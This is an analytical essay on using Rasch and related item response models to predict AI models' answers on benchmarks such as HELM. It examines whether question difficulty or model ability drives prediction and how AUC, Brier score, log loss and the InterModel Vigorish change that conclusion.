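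The increase from 0.83 to 0.87 is better evidence about ability. Both Rasch models give every question its own difficulty and differ only in whether an AI model's ability can vary between datasets, so the increase shows that it does vary. For example, a model that is good at refusing harmful requests may be average at mathematics, and a single value for ability would have to fall somewhere between the two.

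Even separate abilities don't explain all of the pattern. One sample question on Stanford AIMS Lab's page is about whether Jamaica grants citizenship to children who would otherwise be stateless. Only 8 per cent of the models got it right. Luminous Extended, an early model from the German company Aleph Alpha, was one of them, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has the eleventh-highest average score in the matrix, was not. We can't tell from a single answer whether this was luck or a real difference in the two models' knowledge.

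### Comparing the Rasch models with the averages

The ability estimates add little information to the average scores. In an online summary of the study, Truong and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between Rasch ability and average score on Civil Comments, with the same ranking of the models. We would expect this from the earlier result that the Rasch model uses only row and column totals when the matrix is complete. So if the Rasch model predicts much better than the per-model mean on a single dataset, the improvement has to come from the question difficulties.

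The same summary cites the AUCs of 0.85 and 0.83 as evidence that the Rasch model reliably reflects the AI models' performance, but it leaves out the three averages. Someone reading only the summary could easily think the Rasch model did well because it measured the AI models well.

Truong and colleagues conclude from the chart that "a significant portion of the predictive power stems from difficulty modeling" and not from the AI models' abilities. Their wording implies that the per-question mean did clearly better than the per-model mean. We can't tell from it how close the per-question mean came to the Rasch models, which we would need to know to judge how much ability adds.

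The comparison may also slightly understate how well a model's ability predicts its answers. The researchers describe the per-model mean as each AI model's mean training response, but they don't specify whether they calculated it separately for each dataset. If they used one mean for all the datasets, it would depend partly on which benchmarks the model took. In the released matrix, for example, GPT-4 from June 2023 averages 0.794 and o3-mini, released a year and a half later, averages 0.776, probably because the two models answered different sets of questions. Averages distorted in this way would rank the models less accurately within a dataset, which would lower the AUC of the per-model mean.

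The researchers didn't test the additive baseline, which would have shown whether the Rasch model predicts better than simply adding the model and question effects.

### More parameters did not help

Truong and colleagues also fitted the two- and three-parameter models, but neither predicted the hidden answers better than the Rasch model. This was so even though several of the datasets consist of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, where the three-parameter model's guessing floor could have helped.

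The researchers suggest that they had too few AI models to fit the three-parameter model well, because its extra parameters make estimation harder and increase the risk of overfitting. This is plausible because, after they hid a fifth of the answers, each question had between about 32 and 73 answers from which to estimate a difficulty, a discrimination and a guessing rate. Across all questions, the three-parameter model has about 236,000 question parameters, compared with 79,000 for the Rasch model. Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination estimates agree much less than difficulty estimates across translations of the same questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

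It is also possible, given their data, that questions differ in discrimination but the differences hardly change the order of the predictions. AUC would then stay the same even if discrimination were estimated perfectly. Fitting all three response models to the answers of many more AI models would help to decide between the two explanations, because the extra parameters should start to improve the predictions if the problem was too few AI models. The researchers kept the Rasch model and based the rest of the study on it, including a method for predicting difficulty from a question's text.

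### The authors' explanation

Truong and colleagues write that difficulty is the dominant factor in the predictions because the data contain "three orders of magnitude more questions than test takers". The same sentence appears in the preprint, where it was accurate because the data had 217,268 questions and 172 models, or 1,263 questions per model. The final version has 430 questions per model, which is closer to two and a half orders of magnitude.

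## When question difficulty outweighs model ability, and why

If difficulty is the better predictor because there are far more questions than models, adding more questions of the same kind should increase its advantage. Truong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but we check it below with our own calculations.

### Why the number of questions is not the cause

Take one answer from each of two questions with success rates p and p′, where p is the higher rate. The first answer is correct and the second wrong with probability p(1 − p′), and the reverse happens with probability p′(1 − p). The per-question mean ranks the pair correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second. The difference between the two probabilities is simply p − p′, so a wider gap between the questions puts more pairs in the right order. Averaging over all pairs gives

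AUC = 0.5 + D / (4m(1 − m))

where m is the global mean and D is the average gap between the success rates of two questions drawn at random. The formula also works for the per-model mean, with D as the average gap between two models. In the example with models A and B, m is 0.5 and D is 0.37 for questions and 0.05 for models, which gives the AUCs of 0.87 and 0.55.

The formula doesn't include the number of questions or models. Copying every question a thousand times doesn't change the gaps, so both AUCs stay the same. But swapping the spreads of ability and difficulty would swap the two AUCs, regardless of how many questions there were per model.

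The formula assumes that we know the success rates exactly, but in practice we estimate them from a limited number of answers. Having more questions than models makes the per-model mean the more precise estimate, because it averages more answers. On MMLU, 79 models answered the questions, so hiding a fifth of the answers leaves about 63 per question. The standard error of a mean of 63 answers can be as high as 0.06, compared with at most 0.007 for a model with 5,000 answers. If two questions have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, their means over 63 models will put them in the wrong order about one time in eight. Two models with those success rates would almost never be put in the wrong order by their means over 5,000 questions. The per-question mean therefore did better on the HELM data even though the imbalance made it harder to estimate.

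The comparison used hidden answers, where the per-question mean gets no advantage from having more averages than the per-model mean. This undercuts the best argument for Truong and colleagues' explanation, which is that the extra averages let the per-question mean fit the data more closely. It uses 78,712 averages, and the per-model mean uses only 183 (or somewhat more, if each dataset has its own). Even in a matrix of coin tosses, question means over 63 models would account for 1/63, or 1.6 per cent, of the variance in the answers used to calculate them, while model means over 5,000 questions would account for only 0.02 per cent. On hidden coin tosses, both would have an AUC of 0.5.

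It's also possible that they had variety in mind, since a large collection of questions is more likely to include both very easy and very hard ones. In that case, the wide range of difficulty would explain why difficulty outweighs model ability, and the number of questions would matter only because it makes a wide range more likely.

One could test this directly with the released matrix by randomly deleting questions until each dataset has as many questions as models. If the number of questions matters, the AUC of the per-question mean should no longer exceed that of the per-model mean. If only the spread matters, the AUC of the per-question mean should stay about the same, and that of the per-model mean should fall slightly because each model's average would be less precise.

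### Splitting the variation into four parts

Question difficulty predicts more than model ability when the questions vary more in difficulty than the models vary in ability. Analysis of variance measures both kinds of variation by splitting the total variation in a response matrix into four parts.

| Part | What varies | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The models' average success rates | 1% |
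| Question | The questions' average success rates | 55% |
| Interaction | What remains of each model's chance on each question after adding the first two effects | 0% |
| Chance | Whether an answer with a given probability of success turns out correct | 44% |

In the example, the models' averages lie 0.053 above and below the global mean, which gives a variance of 0.003. The questions' averages lie 0.371 above and below it, which gives a variance of 0.138. Half of the answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.25, of which models account for about 1 per cent and questions for 55 per cent. Because variance is calculated from squares, the question effect has 48 times the variance of the model effect although it is only 7 times as large. A model share of only 1 per cent can therefore still give an AUC noticeably above 0.5.

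A small interaction can appear even when models don't have different strengths. Adding equally many medium questions to the example would raise the interaction to 0.4 per cent even though the Rasch model would still hold exactly, because the analysis adds effects on the probability scale rather than the log-odds scale.

If each model answers each question only once, we can't separate the interaction between model and question from chance. When a strong model fails an easy question, we don't know whether it would fail again. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same problem for benchmarks where a language model marks the answers. Its response model has terms for the system, the question, the judge and their interactions, but a single run can't separate the three-way interaction from random noise, so the study used three runs.

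Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, used 30 runs to test 12 models, and separately 10 ways of prompting a single model, on six tasks that ranged from programming to writing sonnets. The largest sources of variation in the results on individual questions were question difficulty, the interaction between system and benchmark, and the interaction between system and question. Differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation.

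About a quarter of the variation remained unexplained (27 per cent for the models and 25 per cent for the prompting methods). Much of this is presumably chance, because the same system can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The large interactions suggest that adding one ability score per system to one difficulty score per question would miss a good deal of the variation on such a varied set of tasks. The exact shares depend partly on the order of the analysis, because Potatmitis and colleagues attributed variation to benchmarks and systems before individual questions.

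Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, split the variation in a much larger collection, the Open LLM Leaderboard, with more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They analysed each model's score on each benchmark, not its individual answers. They grouped the models by architecture, by deployment type (such as chat model or merged model) and by contributor, roughly the account that submitted the model. Adding up their estimates gives a breakdown similar to the one above:

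| Source of variation in scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark difficulty | 43% |
| Model characteristics and their combinations | 27% |
| Interactions between benchmarks and model characteristics | 15% |
| Everything else | 15% |

Of the 27 per cent, contributor alone accounts for 8.6 points, architecture for 4.2 and deployment type for 1.9. Combinations of the three account for the rest. The true share for models could be somewhat larger, because differences between models with the same three labels are counted in the last row.

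The 43 per cent is also uncertain. With only six benchmarks to compare, a Bayesian version of the analysis gave a 95 per cent range of 25 to 79 per cent. The figure measures how much whole benchmarks differ in difficulty. It leaves out differences between questions on the same benchmark, because a benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions. It is therefore limited evidence about the HELM comparison, where the per-question mean had to separate questions within each dataset.

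### Benchmarks on which models differ more

For differences within a benchmark, the best evidence comes from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They fitted Rasch models to 25 benchmarks, with a guessing floor for multiple-choice questions. Before fitting, they calculated two quantities to check that each matrix contained enough information:

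model information = the average of 4p(1 − p) over models, where p is a model's mean score

item information = the average of 4p(1 − p) over questions, where p is a question's mean score

Model information and item information both range from 0 to 1. A mean of 0.5 contributes 1, and a mean of 0 or 1 contributes 0, because a question that every model solves can't help tell the models apart. In the example with A and B, model information is 0.99 and item information is 0.45.

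The two quantities also show whether models or questions differ more. When every model has answered every question, the model means and the question means have the same overall average. The difference between the two quantities then depends only on the spreads:

item information − model information = 4 × (variance of model means − variance of question means)

If model information is lower than item information, the models differ more than the questions do, and if item information is lower, the questions differ more. Comparing these values across benchmarks is less useful because both also fall when a benchmark is very easy or very hard overall.

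| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Model information | Item information | Which differ more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | Contest mathematics | 40 | 0.458 | 0.867 | Models |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 0.463 | 0.730 | Models |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 1,000 | 0.581 | 0.796 | Models |
| MMLU-Pro-Physics | Physics | 1,299 | 0.687 | 0.787 | Models |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 0.843 | 0.852 | Almost equal |
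| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | 0.663 | 0.573 | Questions |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research results with agents | 45 | 0.651 | 0.578 | Questions |
| Minerva-Math | Mathematics | 272 | 0.724 | 0.554 | Questions |
| ScienceQA | Science | 4,241 | 0.659 | 0.434 | Questions |
| USACO | Olympiad programming | 307 | 0.908 | 0.472 | Questions |

Model ability varies more than question difficulty on 15 of the 25 benchmarks, and difficulty varies more on the other 10. The result can differ even between benchmarks on the same subject. Among the same 12 models, ability varies more than difficulty on MATH-500 but less on Minerva-Math.

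The number of questions also seems unlikely to explain these results. Models differ more than questions on MMLU-Pro-Physics, which has 108 questions for each of its 12 models, while tasks differ more than agents on CORE-Bench Hard, which has at most three tasks per agent.

Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The agents had only one attempt at each task, and chance makes the averages of a small group look more spread out. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, model information is 0.709 and item information is 0.674. If only 15 agents took it, the fewest for any agent benchmark, chance alone could account for the difference. Chance couldn't account for the much larger gap on USACO.

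### What makes each spread wider or narrower

Sun and colleagues chose models with very different abilities. For the 21 benchmarks without agents, they divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked one model from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. The 12 models range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Their abilities vary more than those on most leaderboards, which helps explain why the models differed more on 15 benchmarks.

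Weak models would fail nearly everything on the four agent benchmarks, so the analysis instead used published results for 15 to 66 leading proprietary models. On all four, questions differed more in difficulty than models did in ability. We would expect this from a pool of similar frontier models, though the agent tasks may also vary more in difficulty than the questions in other benchmarks.

The Rasch model illustrates how much the choice of models can matter when the questions stay the same. If A and B had abilities of +0.1 and −0.1 instead of +0.5 and −0.5, the per-model mean's AUC would fall from 0.55 to 0.51, and the per-question mean's would rise slightly to 0.88. With abilities of +2 and −2, as far apart as the difficulties, both means would have an AUC of 0.74.

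Saturation, when models solve nearly everything on a benchmark, can make the per-question mean a better or worse predictor. If only some of the questions have become trivial, the per-question mean predicts better because the contrast between these and the remaining hard ones is greater. But if the models keep improving, they eventually fail only the hardest questions. For instance, if A and B each gained three units of ability on the original benchmark, they would solve 99 per cent of the easy questions and 72 per cent of the hard ones. The per-question mean's AUC would fall from 0.87 to 0.78, and the per-model mean's would rise from 0.55 to 0.60.

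Pooling several benchmarks usually widens the spread of difficulty. If every question on one benchmark has a success rate of 0.9 and every question on another has a success rate of 0.4, the per-question mean is no better than chance within each benchmark, but its AUC on the pooled answers is 0.77. The large benchmark effect that Hardy and colleagues found would help the per-question mean in this way. The HELM comparison kept the datasets separate, so the per-question mean did not benefit from pooling there.

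Answer format and wrong answer keys may partly explain the HELM result. On HELM's yes-or-no and multiple-choice datasets, guessing keeps the weakest models' average scores from falling very low, so the models look more alike. Wrong answer keys make the questions look more different, because good models "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. These effects could explain why questions differ more than models even in a pool that runs from GPT-3-era systems to o3-mini, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

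### Whose difficulty is it?

A question's average describes how a particular group of models did on it. It helps to predict a new model's answers only if the new model tends to fail on the same questions. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, give a formula that shows how this depends on the similarity between models. They define a question's difficulty as its mean score over M models. In a simplified case where all models have the same variance σ² over the questions and every two models have the same correlation ρ, the variance of the question means is

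σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

The second term comes from differences between the models and from chance, and it shrinks as models are added. The first term is what the models have in common, and adding similar models doesn't reduce it. In the example with A and B, ρ is 0.56 and σ²ρ is 0.138, the same as the variance of the question effect. So the question effect is the part of the models' successes and failures that they share, whatever the reason.

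Sun and colleagues checked whether their difficulty estimates depended on any one model. For each benchmark without agents, they left out each of the 12 models in turn, refitted the difficulties and compared them with the originals. The average correlation was at least 0.97 on every benchmark, and they concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the two sets of difficulties share 11 models. Even if the models' results had nothing in common, the average over 12 models and the average over 11 of them would have a correlation of √(11/12), or about 0.96. The correlations on three sets of logic puzzles are barely higher, at 0.97 to 0.98. Most of the other correlations are above 0.99, which is better evidence of stability. But a stable estimate may still predict poorly for a model that is unlike the rest. To test this, we would have to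 compare the difficulties from 11 models with the answers of the twelfth.

BestRand, a method by Ling and colleagues for shortening benchmarks, draws many random subsets of questions and gives the questions to a few "probe" models, five by default. It then keeps the subset on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on a larger sample. This avoids subsets that are unusually easy or hard for the probes. It improves the estimated scores of other models only if roughly the same questions are hard for those models as for the probes.

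BestRand worked even when the probes were quite different from the models under test. With probes from other model families, the average error in the estimated benchmark scores was 1.70 percentage points, compared with 1.97 for random subsets. With older probes and newer test models, it was 1.73, compared with 2.01. BestRand also reduced the error when the probes were all weak and the test models strong, and when the probes were all strong and the test models weak.

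So at least some of the difficulty carries over to new families and later models. But the reductions are only about 14 per cent, and because they are reductions in benchmark-score errors, we can't convert them into an AUC for single answers. The other methods, which used detailed records of earlier models' answers to select questions or predict scores, did worse than random subsets in all five of these tests. The overall level of difficulty seems to carry over better than the finer patterns in the answers.

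### Near-copies and shared mistakes

The per-question mean has an unfair advantage when the training data includes close relatives of the model being predicted, such as other versions of Gemini 1.5 on HELM. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are.

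*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case from HELM data, in which two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong option 97 per cent of the time when both got a four-option question wrong. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. One is a vision-language version apparently built on the other. Across the study, models agreed more on their errors if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size.

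A simple calculation shows how much such relatives can matter. Suppose 64 models answer every question by tossing a coin, except that 8 of them always give the same answers as each other. The questions don't differ in difficulty, so the AUC should be 0.5. But if we predict one of the 8 from the average of the other 63 models, the AUC is about 0.91, because seven of those models give identical answers to it. Across all 64 models, the AUC is only about 0.55, because it stays at 0.5 for the other 56. Real relatives are less alike, but the calculation suggests that a few families can make the per-question mean look very good for their own members while changing the overall result only a little.

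Unrelated models make the same mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, often because that option was attractive. As a result, a majority vote of 15 models got 84 per cent of the questions right, below the best single model's 91 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98 per cent.

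An attractive wrong option makes a question harder for most models, so in a matrix of right and wrong answers it looks like any other source of difficulty. It hurts prediction only if it misleads some models and not others. The best model on the Colombian test evidently avoided many of the mistakes that the majority made, so the per-question mean would have underestimated its chance of answering those questions correctly.

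*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a way to distinguish these cases. For each pair of models, it measures how often both give the same wrong answer on GPQA-Diamond. It compares this with the rate expected from how often each model is wrong and how often models outside the pair choose each wrong answer. Any agreement above that rate is specific to the pair. If two models agree no more than expected, their shared mistakes are part of the questions' difficulty.

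Question difficulty and model ability may account for most of the agreement among models on which questions they get right. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would explain. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali changed the order of the options, the pattern followed the letter and not the question. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order, the remaining pattern was barely statistically significant, and Ali traced it to the same model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

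This suggests that the per-question mean mostly reflects difficulty that models share, at least on multiple-choice questions like these, and that closely related models are the main exception. Hiding the answers of a whole model family at once would show how much the per-question mean depended on them in the HELM comparison.

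## How the measure of accuracy changes the answer

Each AUC in the HELM comparison pairs correct answers with wrong ones from anywhere in the same dataset, so the two answers usually come from different AI models and different questions. On MMLU, with 79 AI models and 13,223 questions, only about one pair in 79 comes from a single AI model, and about one in 13,000 from a single question. A response model can rank the correct answer higher because it rates that answer's AI model as stronger, its question as easier, or both, and the AUC doesn't show which. Other measures of the same predictions can give a very different impression of how much ability and difficulty matter.

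### What AUC compares

Under the Rasch model, the AUC is the chance that θ − z for a correct answer is larger than θ′ − z′ for a wrong one. Rearranging this separates ability from difficulty:

AUC = P(θ − z > θ′ − z′) = P(θ − θ′ > z − z′)

The left side of the second form is how much more able the model with the correct answer is, and the right side is how much harder its question was. The pair is in the right order when the left side is larger.

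The AUC is P(θ > θ′) when difficulty is held constant and only ability varies, and P(z < z′) when ability is held constant instead. In the example with models A and B, these limits are 0.55 and 0.87, respectively.

When both difficulty and ability vary, the one with the wider spread determines the result for most pairs. In the example, the two difficulties are 4 units apart and the two abilities only 1 unit apart, so difficulty determines the result for every pair in which the questions differ.

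### Four sets of difficulties for the same agents

Krsteski and Meyer tested the formula on their 17 agent benchmarks. They fitted a Rasch model, kept the fitted abilities, and replaced the fitted difficulties with increasingly inaccurate substitutes. They also recorded how well each substitute ordered the tasks by difficulty, both overall (by rank correlation) and in pairs from the same benchmark.

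| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty | Same-benchmark pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fitted difficulty | 0.937 | 1.000 | 100% |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0.519 | 0% |
| One constant for all tasks | 0.715 | Undefined | 0% |
| The fitted difficulties, shuffled | 0.610 | −0.011 | 50% |

The 0.937 is an upper bound for this matrix. It would be slightly lower on hidden answers because the researchers calculated it from the same answers they used to fit the model.

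A method that had learned nothing about the tasks would still reach 0.715, the ability-only limit. An agent's plain success rate might do even better on these data, because different agents took different benchmarks. An agent that attempted only easy tasks has a high success rate, which helps to predict its other answers, while its fitted ability is adjusted for how easy those tasks were.

Using benchmark averages raises the AUC to 0.806, although the method still can't distinguish between tasks on the same benchmark. The 0.09 increase comes entirely from some benchmarks being harder than others.

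Shuffling does worse than a constant because it adds noise to a ranking that was already somewhat useful. With a constant, the more able agent always gets the higher score. With shuffled difficulties, an able agent often gets a lower score than a weak one because its question was randomly assigned a higher difficulty. In the example of A and B, shuffling gives different difficulties to half of the pairs. The gap of 4 units outweighs any difference in ability, so the order within those pairs is random. The other half keep their AUC of 0.55, so the overall AUC falls to 0.53.

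The size of the drop also gives a rough estimate of how much difficulties vary compared with abilities. If both follow bell curves, a fall from 0.715 to 0.610 means that difficulties vary about 1.8 times as much as abilities. Sun and colleagues similarly found that tasks differed more than agents on all four of their agent benchmarks.

Krsteski and Meyer conclude that AUC is unreliable for judging predicted difficulties. That seems right if one compares an AUC of 0.75 with 0.5, but it is less of a problem if one compares it with 0.715. They criticise Ge and colleagues' use of AUC, but Ge and colleagues did compare their method for new tasks with each agent's own success rate, which guards against measuring improvement from 0.5.

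### Comparing answers from one model

Suppose we calculate the AUC from one AI model's answers only. Then θ and θ′ are the same number and cancel:

AUC within one model = P(z < z′)

The model's ability can't affect the AUC. A per-model mean gives the same prediction for all of the model's answers, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5, even if the mean is perfectly accurate. A Rasch model gets the same AUC whatever ability we assign to the AI model. In the example, the AUC is 0.88 whether we set A's ability correctly at 0.5 or wrongly at −3. But the wrong setting raises the log loss from 0.37 to 1.08, far worse than the 0.69 from predicting a probability of 0.5 every time.

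This matters for two experiments that Truong and colleagues offer as evidence about ability. In the first, they picked a model at random, drew two separate sets of 50 questions from the same dataset, and used the model's results on the first set to predict its answers to the second. One method used the model's average score on the first set as the prediction for every question in the second. The other, the Rasch method, estimated θ from the first set and predicted σ(θ − z), with each question's difficulty z taken from other models' answers. They repeated this for ten models, with ten pairs of sets per model. The Rasch predictions had an average AUC of 0.78 ± 0.07, compared with 0.5 ± 0.07 for the average score. They concluded that the average score depends heavily on which questions are drawn, while the Rasch score generalises.

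If Truong and colleagues calculated each AUC within one model, the experiment can't show whether θ carries over from one question set to another. A model's average score and its θ are the same for every question, so the average score had to get 0.5, and the θ from the first set played no part in the 0.78. The experiment only compared having a list of question difficulties with not having one. The natural baseline would have been each question's mean score over the other models. This should also get about 0.78, because it puts the questions in the same order as the Rasch difficulties do when the same models have answered all of them. Comparing log losses or the ability estimates themselves could test whether θ carries over. Truong and colleagues compared ability estimates in a separate experiment with deliberately easy and hard sets.

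It isn't certain that they calculated the AUCs this way. A constant prediction within one model gives 0.5 every time, so the average score should have had no spread at all, and they report ±0.07. Neither the paper nor the slides on an earlier version specifies which answers went into each AUC. Three possibilities are easy to check with rough calculations:

- Pooling the ten models would have let the average score separate strong models from weak ones. If their success rates ran evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, it would have had an AUC of about 0.63.
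- Pooling the ten pairs of sets for a single model would keep the average at 0.5, but the spread would be only about 0.03.
- Breaking ties at random instead of counting them as half would give an average of 0.5 and a spread of about 0.08.

The last comes closest, but nothing in the paper suggests the researchers did it. An average of 0.5 makes it unlikely that many comparisons were between models of clearly different ability. The ±0.07 for the Rasch predictions is also about what chance alone would produce if each AUC came from 50 answers by one model.

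### Predicting ability from training compute

In the second experiment, Truong and colleagues predicted each AI model's ability from the amount of computation that went into training it:

θ = κ₀ + κ₁ log(training compute)

They had compute figures for 77 models, fitted the formula's two constants on 80 per cent of them, and tested it on the remaining 15 or so. The AUC was 0.84 on the data used for fitting and 0.82 on the held-out data. They took this as evidence that the formula works for models not used to fit it.

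The paper describes computing the AUC "for each model". If that means one AUC per AI model, the predicted abilities again have no effect on it, and it would still have been 0.82 if the formula had assigned abilities at random. The AUC would then show that question difficulties estimated from some models also hold for others, which is useful to know but unrelated to compute. The preprint, which had compute figures for only 67 models, reported the same two AUCs, as one might expect if the abilities made no difference.

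The paper calculates DeepSeek-V3's training compute from all 685 billion of its parameters, but the model uses only about 37 billion for each token, so the figure is about 18 times too high. An error of that size could noticeably raise the model's predicted ability, but it couldn't change an AUC based on that model's answers alone, so this kind of test can miss it.

If the researchers pooled the models instead, the predicted abilities had some effect on the AUC. To measure that effect, we would need the AUC with one constant ability for all the held-out models, which they don't report. A more direct test would compare the held-out models' predicted abilities with those fitted from their actual answers.

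Part of the paper's theory depends on this result. Truong and colleagues suggest that ability may measure how well a model matches the internet text it was trained on, and that difficulty may measure how far a question is from that text. One of their two reasons is that compute predicts ability reliably. That may well be true, since larger training runs tend to produce better models, but an AUC computed within single models is not evidence for it.

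### Comparing answers to one question

The opposite calculation computes the AUC over different models' answers to a single question. The difficulties cancel, so the AUC is P(θ > θ′). The per-question mean has an AUC of exactly 0.5, and only information about the models can improve on that.

| Response model | All answers | Within one model | Within one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-model mean | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
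| Per-question mean | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Rasch model | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

These are the AUCs for A and B. Ability looks almost useless in the first column because the per-model mean can't represent the large differences in difficulty between questions. It does rather better at comparing models on the same question. The last column matters most for choosing between two models on a known set of questions, and the middle column matters for dropping questions that a new model is sure to pass. Almost all the pairs behind a pooled AUC differ in both model and question.

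The Rasch model doesn't beat the better of the two averages in either of the last two columns, because it ranks the questions in the same order for every model and the models in the same order for every question. On a complete matrix, the plain averages give the same rankings. This gives a simple test for interaction. If a response model has a higher AUC within single models than the per-question mean does, it must have either better estimates of difficulty or information about which questions suit which model.

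With a fifth of the answers hidden, a HELM question has only about 8 to 18 test answers, so its within-question AUC is noisy. If those answers are all correct or all wrong, there are no pairs to compare. It is better to add up the correctly ordered pairs within each question and divide by the total number of pairs than to average thousands of separate AUCs. Stanford AIMS Lab's released matrix has the answers needed to calculate both kinds of AUC for HELM.

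### Scoring the difficulties themselves

When the goal is to predict difficulty, one can leave out the agents and compare predicted difficulties with fitted ones. Krsteski and Meyer use two such measures to judge difficulty predictions made from task descriptions.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of tasks within a benchmark that the predictions rank correctly. Random predictions score 0.5. Krsteski and Meyer count a tie as a failure, so a constant prediction scores 0. This makes it look much worse than shuffled difficulties, even though neither contains information about the tasks. Counting ties as half, as AUC does, would give both 0.5.

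Spearman's rank correlation compares the two complete rankings, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When calculated over all 17 benchmarks, it has the same weakness as a pooled AUC, because a predictor that only recognises which benchmark a question comes from gets a correlation of 0.519. Krsteski and Meyer therefore rescale the difficulties so that every benchmark has the same mean and spread, and use the rescaled values as the target for prediction.

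Both measures compare predictions with the fitted difficulties, as if these were the true difficulties. When few agents have tried a task, its fitted difficulty is a noisy estimate, so even a method that predicted the true difficulties perfectly would score below 1. Neither one measures how well we can predict a particular agent's result, which also depends on the agent's ability and on luck.

### Log loss and the Brier score

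Unlike an AUC computed within one model, log loss and the Brier score penalise a prediction that ranks the questions correctly but misjudges the model's ability. Both scores are hard to interpret without a stated baseline, usually the global mean. A Brier score of 0.11 would be good on a benchmark where half of the answers are correct, but poor on one where 95 per cent are correct, because predicting 0.95 every time would score 0.05.

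With A and B, the per-model mean lowers the global mean's Brier score by 1 per cent and the per-question mean lowers it by 55 per cent, which match the shares from the analysis of variance. The Rasch model lowers it by the sum, 56 per cent, and each effect's contribution is the same whichever is added first. These results hold for any complete matrix if we know the averages exactly and add the two effects together, as the additive baseline does. The Brier score is therefore a better basis than AUC for stating what share of the predictable variation comes from difficulty.

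### The InterModel Vigorish

Psychometricians have a newer measure that always compares two sets of predictions. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2024), in *The InterModel Vigorish as a lens for understanding (and quantifying) the value*, apply it to tests and questionnaires. (A vigorish is a bookmaker's cut.)

The calculation turns each set of predictions into a biased coin. We take the log loss of the predictions and find the coin that is equally hard to predict, which means finding the chance of heads w, between 0.5 and 1, for which

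−w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w) = log loss

Useless predictions on a benchmark where half of the answers are correct correspond to a fair coin, with w = 0.5. Perfect predictions correspond to a coin that always lands heads. If the baseline's coin is w₀ and the better model's coin is w₁, the InterModel Vigorish (IMV) is

IMV = (w₁ − w₀) / w₀

The IMV is the expected profit, per dollar bet on heads, of someone who knows that the coin's true chance of heads is w₁ and bets at odds that would be fair if it were w₀.

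Domingue and colleagues calculated it for 89 sets of human answers, with a median of 1,500 people and 36 questions. They held out a quarter of the answers at a time. Their first baseline was the per-question mean, so the first row shows how much knowing people's abilities improves the prediction once difficulty is known.

| Improvement | Average IMV on human data |
|---|---|
| Per-question mean to Rasch model | 0.075 |
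| Rasch to two-parameter model | 0.006 |
| Two- to three-parameter model | 0.0002 |

Adding ability improved predictions about 12 times as much as adding discrimination, and adding a guessing floor barely improved them. The gain from ability varied a lot between datasets, reaching 0.47 on a four-question survey of attitudes to abortion, where "ability" is a person's general attitude. On the 60 datasets large enough to fit it, a two-parameter model with two abilities per person had an average IMV of 0.003 over the version with one, and the biggest gains tended to be on personality questionnaires.

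Truong and colleagues suggest that the two- and three-parameter models failed to beat the Rasch model on HELM because there were too few AI models. The human datasets typically had many more test-takers, yet the extra parameters still improved the predictions only slightly. If AI models' answers behave like people's in this respect, more AI models might not have changed the HELM result much.

Domingue and colleagues argue that IMVs are comparable across very different datasets, with the caveat here that the IMV of a piece of information depends heavily on what the baseline already contains. In their simulations, abilities and difficulties had the same spread. Going from the global mean to the per-question mean had an IMV of about 0.3, and going from there to the Rasch model, which adds ability, had an IMV of about 0.1. Ability would presumably have had the larger IMV if it had been added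 first, so these values don't show that difficulty was three times as valuable.

Near w = 0.5, the log loss hardly changes as the coin becomes more biased, so even a tiny reduction in log loss corresponds to a large change in w. The example with A and B shows how strong the effect can be:

| Measure of improvement | Ability added first | Ability added after difficulty | Difficulty added first | Difficulty added after ability |
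|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in AUC | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Reduction in Brier score | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Reduction in log loss | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.308 | 0.316 |
| IMV | 0.107 | 0.008 | 0.742 | 0.586 |

The predictions are the same in every row. Difficulty matters more here by all four measures, but the result for ability depends on the measure. By log loss, knowing the models' abilities improves the predictions twice as much when we already know the difficulties as when we don't. By IMV, it improves them less than a tenth as much.

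### What a study should report

None of these numbers alone can show how much of a response model's success comes from difficulty. Measuring that requires several of them, each compared with the baseline that would reveal an uninformative result.

| To find out | Report | Next to |
|---|---|---|
| How well the response model predicts held-out answers | AUC and log loss | The three simple averages and the additive baseline |
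| How well it orders questions for a given AI model | AUC within single models | The per-question mean |
| How well it orders AI models on a given question | AUC within single questions | The per-model mean |
| How much ability and difficulty each contribute | Reduction in Brier score | The reduction with the two added in the opposite order |
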